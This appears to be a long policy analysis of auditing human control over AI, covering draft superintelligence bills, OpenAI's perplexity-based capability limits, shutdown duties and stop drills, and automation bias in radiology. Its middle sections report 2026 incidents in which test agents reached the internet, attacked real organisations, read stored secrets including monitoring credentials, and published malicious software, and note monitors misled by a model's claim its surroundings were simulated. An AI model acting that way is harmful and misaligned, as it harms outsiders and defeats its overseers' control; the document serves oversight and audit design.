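ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, drafted the British bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. The group published its draft as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Parliament's version may differ, and an inspector would have to work from that version.

Section 3 of the draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence. It is more specific than "disempowerment of humanity", and an auditor could test parts of it, for instance by having a model attack a replica of a police dispatch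 system. But disabling one dispatch system for an hour is far less than neutralising the police, and the draft does not specify how much disruption would meet the definition.

Because the banned system is hard to test for, much of the draft concerns its precursors. Section 5 lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The government would prescribe precautions against any "material" improvement in these skills, meaning one that a relevant expert would consider a meaningful increase. Suppose one model completes 30 of 100 intrusion tasks and its successor completes 45. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but an expert still has to decide whether it is meaningful. Regulations could set thresholds, but the draft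 treats these as evidence, not conclusive proof.

The draft could cover ordinary security work, because training a model to find weaknesses in customers' networks also makes it better at attacking those networks. Under section 7, activities designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

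Section 6 makes it an offence, with the same maximum penalties, to intentionally pursue AI research carried out by an AI system acting with "material autonomy". A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". A laboratory could therefore comply by having someone approve the aims and methods before each material stage, so the clause works much like a duty of human control.

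An auditor could check whether each approval came first by comparing its time with the start of the experiment. The draft leaves "material stage" undefined, however. A laboratory might call a three-month project one stage, while a prosecutor might count each of its 500 experiments. The clause also asks only whether a person approved the work, so someone who approved every plan unread would arguably satisfy it. (There is a drafting slip too, as the definition of material autonomy refers to itself when it presumably means the subsection before it.)

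The draft would let inspectors test a company's AI systems by entering its premises, operating the systems and requiring technical help. Inspectors could also forbid the company to watch the test or keep the test's design, which would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass. These powers cover the AI system, but the draft does not expressly let inspectors plant errors in an employee's work.

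Sobel argues that the government should treat superintelligence as a national security priority and press for international talks, particularly as the United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027. Ministers have been more cautious. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister accepted that superintelligence might be developed but stressed the uncertainty about it and said that existing rules already apply to AI. The government will not support Sobel's bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because parliamentary time is short (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

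### Four hundred approvals an hour

A precursor skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". Under section 5(4) of the draft, a system still acts independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". It also does so if people only supply resources or access, or carry out steps at the system's direction, without otherwise exercising "meaningful human direction or control over the material steps".

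Suppose an agent runs an online business. It opens accounts with suppliers, sets prices, borrows money and spends the profits on rented servers. An employee must approve each action and approves one every nine seconds. Is the agent acquiring money independently?

The pace is some evidence that the approval is perfunctory. If each action has a 150-word description and the employee reads 240 words a minute, reading the descriptions for an hour's approvals would take more than four hours. But the average could hide longer reviews of some actions. If 380 of the actions were routine price changes that took four seconds each, the employee would have 104 seconds for each of the other 20. An auditor should therefore compare the time spent on small and large decisions, because an employee who spends nine seconds on both a £5 purchase and a £50,000 loan is probably not considering either.

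The auditor would get better evidence by planting errors. Over ten hours, the auditor could hide 40 bad actions among 4,000, such as payments to an unknown account or loans at ten times the normal interest rate, and have software block any that the employee approves. Suppose the employee rejects 2 of the 40 bad actions and 198 of the 3,960 sound ones. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 5%, so d′ is zero despite the 200 rejections in the log.

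With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 1% to 17%. Even at the top of that range, the employee would miss more than four bad actions in five. If the employee had caught 36 of the 40 without rejecting many sound actions, it would be hard to call the approval perfunctory, however quick it was, at least for errors of that kind.

The auditor should also look beyond the approvals. A manager may have chosen the products, capped the borrowing and decided each morning how much to spend on servers. The manager would then have directed the material steps even if the employee's clicks added nothing. Alternatively, the agent may have chosen the strategy and asked the employee to show a passport to the bank. The employee might have examined that request carefully and still have carried out a step at the agent's direction.

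All this evidence shows how people supervised the agent, but section 5(4) covers a system that *could* exercise the skill with only perfunctory human involvement, however well people supervise it in practice. An auditor could test for this in a simulated market by replacing the employee with a script that approves everything. If the agent still makes enough money to rent its servers, it has the skill independently. Section 5(4) therefore sets part of a capability ceiling, although its wording resembles a duty of human control.

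A prosecutor can still use evidence about the employee. If the employee's involvement was perfunctory, nobody else directed the work and the agent still succeeded, the agent has demonstrated the skill. But a company cannot use an employee's careful approval to show that the agent lacks the skill, because the agent might have succeeded without that approval.

### Auditors inside the laboratories

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to a duty of control. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that repeatedly improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license models and set standards for testing,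 kill switches and human control.

An auditor could verify part of this from records. If a model rewrites its own shutdown script, a protected log should record the change and whether a person ordered it. The bill would help preserve this evidence by making it a crime for employees to disable logging. A change to a model's objectives is much harder to detect, because those objectives are not written in a file that an auditor can compare over time. An auditor also cannot measure "human control" until the agency writes its standards.

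Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. They could repeat tests whenever a model or its overseers changed, whereas a visiting auditor might see only a well-prepared demonstration. But auditors who work beside the same engineers for years may become reluctant to criticise them, even though they report to the agency. They would also still need ground truth, which working inside the laboratory does not provide.

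Khanna defends the bill by arguing that AI poses a "civilizational extinction risk", and he based it on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR. The summary is open to the same complaint of vagueness as the Sanders bill, because AI already helps build its successors and "self-improving" could cover anything from one useful suggestion to a fully automated laboratory.

Two Democrats and one Republican are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, and Maloy wants an outside party to check companies' work. The AI publication Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026)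 that the discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

The discussion draft would let a regulator require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". "Meaningful" is as vague as "perfunctory", but "specified levels" would let the regulator set a number. A rule might require overseers to catch more than 80% of planted errors of a given kind while rejecting no more than 5% of sound actions. An overseer whose true catch rate was exactly 80% would have a 4.4% chance of catching all 14 errors in a 14-error test, so that is the shortest test that could show a higher rate at the usual 5% significance level. If the regulator allowed one miss, the test would need 22 errors.

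A regulator could instead require one reviewer for every 50 agents, or ten seconds for every approval, but either rule would have the weakness of a checklist.

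## OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

The only number those bills attach to a capability ceiling is 10^25 computing operations, the point at which the Sanders pause would begin. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has proposed limits based on a different number. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding.

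The proposal's two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and say that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

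Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that takes its title from the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principles, since a limit that moves only after a company has proved its safeguards still restrains the company. The criticism is fairer to the post as it stands, which, as Constantin notes, does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had been more specific about enforcement in September, suggesting in *An Alien Mind* that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety bars for continued development.

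### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's preferred measure of capability is perplexity. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how well the resulting base model predicts text that it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

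Here N is the number of tokens in the test, p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives half the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 also scores 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better on both scales.

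Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training better predictors. He published OpenAI's scores as a first step towards a shared measure. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, which is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

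The great advantage for an auditor is that the correct next token is whatever the writer wrote, so the auditor can score a model far more capable than any available expert. The score is also hard to inflate if the auditor uses secret text, because a company that has not seen the text cannot make a weak model predict it well. The estimate is precise too. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 across tokens, a million tokens give a standard error of about 0.0015, ignoring correlation between neighbouring tokens.

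Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a count of operations misses. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far below outside estimates.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, partly because they may split the same text into different tokens. Suppose one model treats "uploads" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into "up" and "loads" and gives each part 1/2. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 on it and the second a perplexity of 2. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. An auditor would still have to run the same text through every company's base model and verify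 that each one was the base of the product on sale.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so the two disagree less than some headlines suggested. Since each company tests on its own code, outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

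The first drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures below for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
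|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. A model with a very low loss is probably capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable after further training.

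Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a ceiling would miss. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity. The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. If the ratio holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from given, a perplexity ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress. That might still be worth having, but a company could stay under the ceiling for years while its models moved steadily further ahead of their overseers.

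Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure, for instance by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Faking a better perplexity is hard, but a company that faces a ceiling wants its model to look worse. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Less drastically, a company could train a model with a loss of 0.76 to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion, which would raise its loss to about 0.96, most of the way back to GPT-3.5's. An auditor who looked at the losses token by token would notice this, but might not notice that a company had left some code out of pretraining and trained the model on it later.

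The last drawback is that a limit covering only pretraining would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* gives some support for this warning. It describes how a model with apparently good values can learn to bend its reasoning to reach difficult objectives if it is trained hard enough on them.

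The same essay also gives a reason to worry about pretraining. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable. One cause is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Neither company has published evidence that settles whether this is a greater danger than the worse motives that reinforcement learning may give a model.

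Faisal reports that, instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests in which models try to evade their monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results.

### A sudden fall in loss

METR, the evaluator whose estimate Reason cited against the Sanders bill, analysed OpenAI's scores for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) and fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one.

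The change of pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would mean the steep line shows OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the line's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

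Other measures of capability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use long outputs. If so, a base model could become much better at predicting single tokens without a matching jump in what the finished system achieves over thousands of tokens. The reverse happened earlier. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was much more capable. An auditor who tracked only the loss would have seen almost no progress in those years and then concluded in 2026 that there was an emergency.

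### From capability to control

OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to people, but AI passed human level on the perplexity scale long ago. *measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, was already superhuman at predicting the next token. People can compete only on tokens chosen because they matter to us, such as the country that follows "Nairobi, the capital of", but perplexity gives equal weight to guessing that "capital" will follow "the". GPT-2 struggled to keep a page of text coherent, and anybody running it could turn it off, so beating people at this task plainly did not put it beyond human control.

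OpenAI could reply that human level is irrelevant and the scale is useful because researchers can see what models at each level can do. But they can only see this for levels models have already reached, and would have to guess what models at the next level could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A threshold relative to people would also require rating the people, as in experiments that score the overseer and the system on the same scale.

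Even a perfect capability score would not measure the overseer. Perplexity is calculated only from the model's probabilities and the text. Suppose two companies use the same model to repair their ZIP programs. At the first, a reviewer catches eight in ten faulty fixes and can stop an installation. At the second, an employee approves every fix and the software installs it automatically. The model has the same perplexity at both companies, but only the first has any control over it.

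The same is true of two of Kaplan's measures, the capability score and the speed of AI research. The test of whether a model can evade monitors comes closer, because its result depends on the monitor as well as the model. But an auditor still could not learn from it whether a person reads the monitor's warnings or has the authority to act on them.

An auditor can use a capability score to decide when to test control again. A reviewer's hit rate from March is a poor guide to how well the reviewer will check a model that arrives in September and makes subtler mistakes. A rule could bar a company from deploying a base model whose loss falls below a set level until an auditor has repeated the planted-error tests, tried to get harmful actions past the monitors and had somebody give the order to stop. If better pretraining does weaken monitoring, as Pachocki reports, a fall in loss is a particularly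 good reason to check the monitors. The rule could also restrict what the company does in the meantime. Faisal describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research.

A high loss doesn't rule out high capability, so the rule would need a second trigger for gains made after pretraining, such as a rise of five points on a capability index. o1 would have set this off even though its loss was the same as GPT-4o's. The auditor also needs time to prepare the tests. If this takes three months and the loss is falling by 0.156 a year, preparation has to start when the loss is still about 0.04 above the threshold. At the slower pace of 2022 to 2025, the loss would have taken nearly two years to fall that far.

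## Shutdown duties and the AI agent incidents of 2026

Stopping a system takes less knowledge than judging its work, and the commands for stopping it change little when a better model arrives. As the capability gap widens, a duty to be able to stop a system should therefore hold up better than a duty to judge its outputs. A bill in the US Congress would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute discovered that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests, and published detailed accounts. Most of the delay in those cases came before anyone gave an order to stop.

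### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

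Each company would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend accounts or patterns of use that look dangerous, and shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider whether to require gentler measures, such as slowing the model or moving dependent work to a backup, and whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. Bainbridge makes a similar point about aircraft in flight.

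The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident is one in which a system interfered with a lawful shutdown, hid something from a monitor, pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or unintentionally killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. This power is narrower than the one described in POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which covers models that the government deems too dangerous. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

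None of these events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the OpenAI incident, yet that incident began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could rely on that omission. The exclusion sensibly protects a company that deliberately tests whether its model resists shutdown from facing an emergency order whenever the model does. Excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment would still protect such tests, and the bill would then cover the OpenAI incident.

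The bill requires a company to preserve a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and telemetry (automatic records of what it did) only after the company receives an order. The government must then verify that the company complied, but the bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown switch beforehand. A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but it has no duty to monitor its systems, so it does not have to report incidents it never notices.

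The bill had not passed by 6 August, when Lieu said Congress needed to finish it this year (CNBC, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### OpenAI had the switch and Hugging Face had the alarm

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards turned off, and believed it had isolated the agents from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those messages were.

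A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the internal network, but on-call staff decided that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly emphasizes this decision. The staff knew what had caused the alert and had the power to stop the run, but they seem to have lacked a rule that made such a finding sufficient reason to do so.

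OpenAI repaired the affected server in early July and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity involving internal accounts and raised the alert that finally led to a stop. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders began halting the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

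Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how language models sorting through its security records helped to flag the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend. The company could remove the agents from its own systems, but it did not know whose model they were running on and could not turn them off. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI could turn the agents off, but for three days after the disclosure it did not know that it needed to.

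### Months in the transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing the records of 141,006 past test runs on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which a model had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests both believed that the models had no internet access, and the models were told this in their instructions, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

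In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points midway through the episode, the model usually continued the attack, so Anthropic suspects that the stop was lucky.

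The first review missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been unable to abort its task and then broke into outside systems. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, expecting agents to use it to download tools. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

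| Incident | Who noticed, and from which records | Time before they noticed | What staff believed about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI's security monitoring, from account activity | 11.5 days after agents regained internet access | Agents could not reach the internet |
| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, from stored transcripts | Roughly three months for the earliest | Models had no internet access |
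| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months | Models had no internet access |
| AISI, July | AISI's security team, from network traffic | About three days | Agents would use the internet only for tools |

Anthropic's seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person could have stopped any of them before it finished. But although records existed, nobody had read the relevant ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards.

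Keeping logs for a long time still mattered. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum Article 26 sets for deployers of high-risk systems, would have lost every record from January before August.

### The stop drill

An auditor can measure these delays with a stop drill, an unannounced exercise in which an agent does something harmless that the company's own rules forbid. For example, the agent might send dummy files to an outside server the auditor owns. One or two executives know about the drill in advance so they can end it if something goes wrong, but the people on duty are not told. The auditor takes four measurements, and the OpenAI incident illustrates each.

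| Measure | How to take it | OpenAI in July |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first forbidden action to the first alert that leads somebody to investigate | 11.5 days |
| Time to decide | From that alert to the order to stop | At most 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Time to halt | From the order until the last copy stops | About ten days for the whole model family |
| Share halted | Copies stopped, divided by all copies that were running | Below 100% until 29 July |

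The first order covered only the tests, and OpenAI later widened it to every version of the main model. By 23 July staff had reported all of them shut down, but on 29 July the company found one more running. The auditor should therefore count copies from an independent source, such as the bill for computing power. If the company's control panel supplies both the number stopped and the total, a copy missing from the panel is missing from both numbers, and the share of copies stopped still comes out at 100%.

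If a company's staff monitor an agent only from nine to five on weekdays, they cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An agent that misbehaves just after five on a Friday could go unchecked for 64 hours. An auditor who visits during office hours would miss this gap, but if the auditor runs two drills at random times, there is about a 94% chance that at least one will fall outside office hours.

One successful drill proves little. Even if a company passes ten out of ten, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it would pass more than about 74% of the time. Halting a whole product ten times would be expensive, so an auditor could run frequent drills that end when somebody gives the order to halt, and a full halt perhaps once a year.

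### Two minutes to halt, nine hours to notice

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of an agent that repairs customers' software. At 10 p.m., the auditor has one copy start sending two dummy files a minute to the outside server. An employee sees them in the overnight log at 7 a.m. and takes 20 minutes to reach the manager who can order a stop. The switch then halts all 200 copies in two minutes.

| Stage | Duration | Files sent |
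|---|---|---|
| Notice | 9 hours | 1,080 |
| Decide | 20 minutes | 40 |
| Halt | 2 minutes | 4 |
| Total | 9 hours 22 minutes | 1,124 |

An instant shutdown switch would have prevented four of the 1,124 transfers, while halving the time it took to notice the problem would have prevented 540. The company could spend heavily on a better switch and barely reduce what an agent can do before it stops.

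Now suppose the bill for computing power shows 208 copies, because a researcher had started eight more on separate machines. The company halted 200 of the 208, or 96%. If the fault were in the model and the other eight began sending files at the same rate, they would send 960 in the next hour. Halting the agents also does not undo what they have done. Stopping Claude Mythos 5 would not have taken down the package it published, which stayed online for about an hour until the registry's own security systems removed it. An auditor should therefore check what the planted agent left behind as well as whether it stopped.

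This company would do very well if judged only on its switch, and it could probably satisfy the AI Kill Switch Act as drafted. But it would have failed a duty to ensure that people can stop harm. Its overseers could halt the agent at any time, which the first section called causal power, but for nine hours they lacked the epistemic access to know that they should.

### Deciding when to stop

The 27 June decision shows that noticing what an agent has done is not enough either. Responders who understand its actions may still disagree about whether they are serious, particularly when the agent knows more about computer security than they do. A company can make the decision easier by setting boundaries that anyone can recognise. For example, an employee needs little expertise to see that an agent has contacted an address outside an approved list, and the company can decide in advance that this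 is always a reason to stop the agent.

It can also change what happens when nobody is sure. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss if a real one continues, and C the cost of a pause. Pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > C

If a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and an escape would cost $10 million, the company should pause whenever the chance of a real escape exceeds 0.5%. Staff who pause only when they are fairly sure of an escape are using far too high a threshold.

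OpenAI's new procedure follows this reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem. For the most severe alerts, the teams it pages are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the example above, meeting those limits and taking two minutes to halt the activity would cut the total to 62 minutes and 124 files, provided the monitor recognised the first transfer immediately. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

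For its riskiest tests, Anthropic uses a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts a person, who decides whether to restart the agent. This removes most of the delay because the agent stops without waiting for a human decision.

Both approaches will produce false alarms, and a company that halted everything at the slightest sign of trouble would score well in a stop drill. The auditor should therefore count unnecessary stops in ordinary weeks too. Staff who see frequent false alarms could learn to ignore real ones. Anthropic found something similar in its training programme, where human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

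Monitors can also be wrong in ways that a simple drill would miss. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. An auditor could test for this failure in a drill by having the planted agent write that its surroundings are simulated, then checking whether anyone gets an alert.

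## Doctors reading scans with AI advice

A stop drill tests whether people notice that an agent has broken a rule, but most oversight consists of judging whether ordinary outputs are right. Medicine has the best measurements of how well skilled people do this. Surgery, biopsies and later illness show the correct diagnosis for many scans, and researchers can attach false advice to old scans without endangering patients.

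### Wrong advice and experienced readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each scan, but the system was a sham. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten scans, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the other 40 suggestions were wrong.

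| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced group's 60-point gap in the table is the difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much wrong advice lowered their accuracy compared with no advice. If they would have rated 60% of the scans correctly alone, for example, right advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

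*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 scans both with and without AI, which raised false alarms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers, but each group made only 30 of these readings, too few to conclude that the AI's false alarms don't influence experts.

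A false all-clear from AI may keep a radiologist from looking closely enough at a cancer to judge it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. They looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time. Requiring them to write down their reasons for agreeing with the AI would not have helped much if they had never properly looked at the cancer.

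The evidence on advice from language models is mixed. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's advice was free of errors, while the researchers had inserted serious errors into the other's. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower. By contrast, in an experiment reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' accuracy held steady when a model gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%.

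These two results need not conflict. Qazi and colleagues compared bad advice with good advice, so even a physician who ignored every error would have lacked the help the other group received. To tell whether bad advice misled physicians, an auditor has to know what they would have answered without any advice.

### Recording the answer before the advice

The auditor can get that information by having the doctor commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. The doctor reads a scan whose true diagnosis the auditor knows and enters a diagnosis, which the software locks. The software then shows the AI's advice, which the auditor has made wrong for some scans, and the doctor gives a final answer. To measure automation bias, the auditor takes the scans on which the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong, and calculates the share on which the doctor switched to a wrong answer. The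 auditor should also calculate how often right advice corrects a wrong answer, because a doctor who always ignores the AI would get a perfect score on the first measure.

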